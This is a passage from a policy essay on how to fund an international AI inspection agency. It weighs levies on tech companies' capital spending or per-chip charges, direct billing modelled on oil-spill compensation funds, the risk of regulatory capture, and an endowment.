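| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $59–62 million | 27% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $51 million | 23% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $41–44 million | 19% |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $216–222 million | |

Keeping two inspectors on duty day and night at each of 500 data centres could cost €880 million. Even that would take only about 13 cents per $100, which is too little to make any company cancel a data centre.

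Capital spending is a flawed base for the levy. It includes Amazon's warehouses, and companies could avoid some of the levy by renting data centres from others. It also rises and falls with the business cycle, so if investment halved, the agency would lose half its income but still have to inspect all the existing chips. A levy on these four companies alone would also leave out China and many American developers, and China might not trust inspectors paid entirely by American companies.

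Collecting the money is harder than setting the rate. If the US government collected it as an ordinary tax, Congress would still have to vote each year to pass it on, and the agency would depend on annual government payments, as the OPCW does now. The agency could instead bill companies directly, as the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds do to compensate victims of tanker spills. Member governments report which companies received more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, and those companies pay the funds. Governments would have to write similar duties into an AI treaty and national law. A government could still repeal its law, but that takes longer and attracts more attention than leaving a bill unpaid.

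Chip makers would be easier to bill than data centre owners because there are fewer of them. If the world adds about 30 million AI chips over the next year, a charge of $7 on each would raise $210 million. A chip costs around $25,000, so buyers would barely notice. The charge could also pay for entering each chip in a registry, which would give the agency an inventory. China would have to charge its own manufacturers in the same way.

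A different danger arises if companies pay the agency directly, because it may start to treat them as customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an American bank regulator called the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and banks could choose a different regulator by changing their legal status. Washington Mutual paid the most, supplying 12–15 per cent of the office's revenue. The office was lenient with the bank, which collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the regulator. By comparison, Amazon would pay 30 per cent of the levy in the table.

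The fees were only part of the problem. The European Central Bank also charges the banks it supervises, more than €600 million a year in total, but they can't choose another supervisor and have no say in the amount. An AI levy would need the same protections: the treaty would have to fix the rate, bar companies from sitting on the body that spends the money, and prevent developers from escaping the levy by moving their headquarters. The last condition would be hard to meet unless nearly every country with large data centres joined.

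Governments could end the agency's dependence on annual payments by collecting the money once and putting it in an endowment. If an endowment can safely spend 4 per cent of its value each year, it would need $4.7 billion to provide $188 million a year. A single levy of 64 cents on every $100 the four companies spend in 2026 would raise that. But members would have less control over an agency that wasted money, and they would have to add to the endowment if the number of chips kept growing. The country whose banks held the money could also freeze it.
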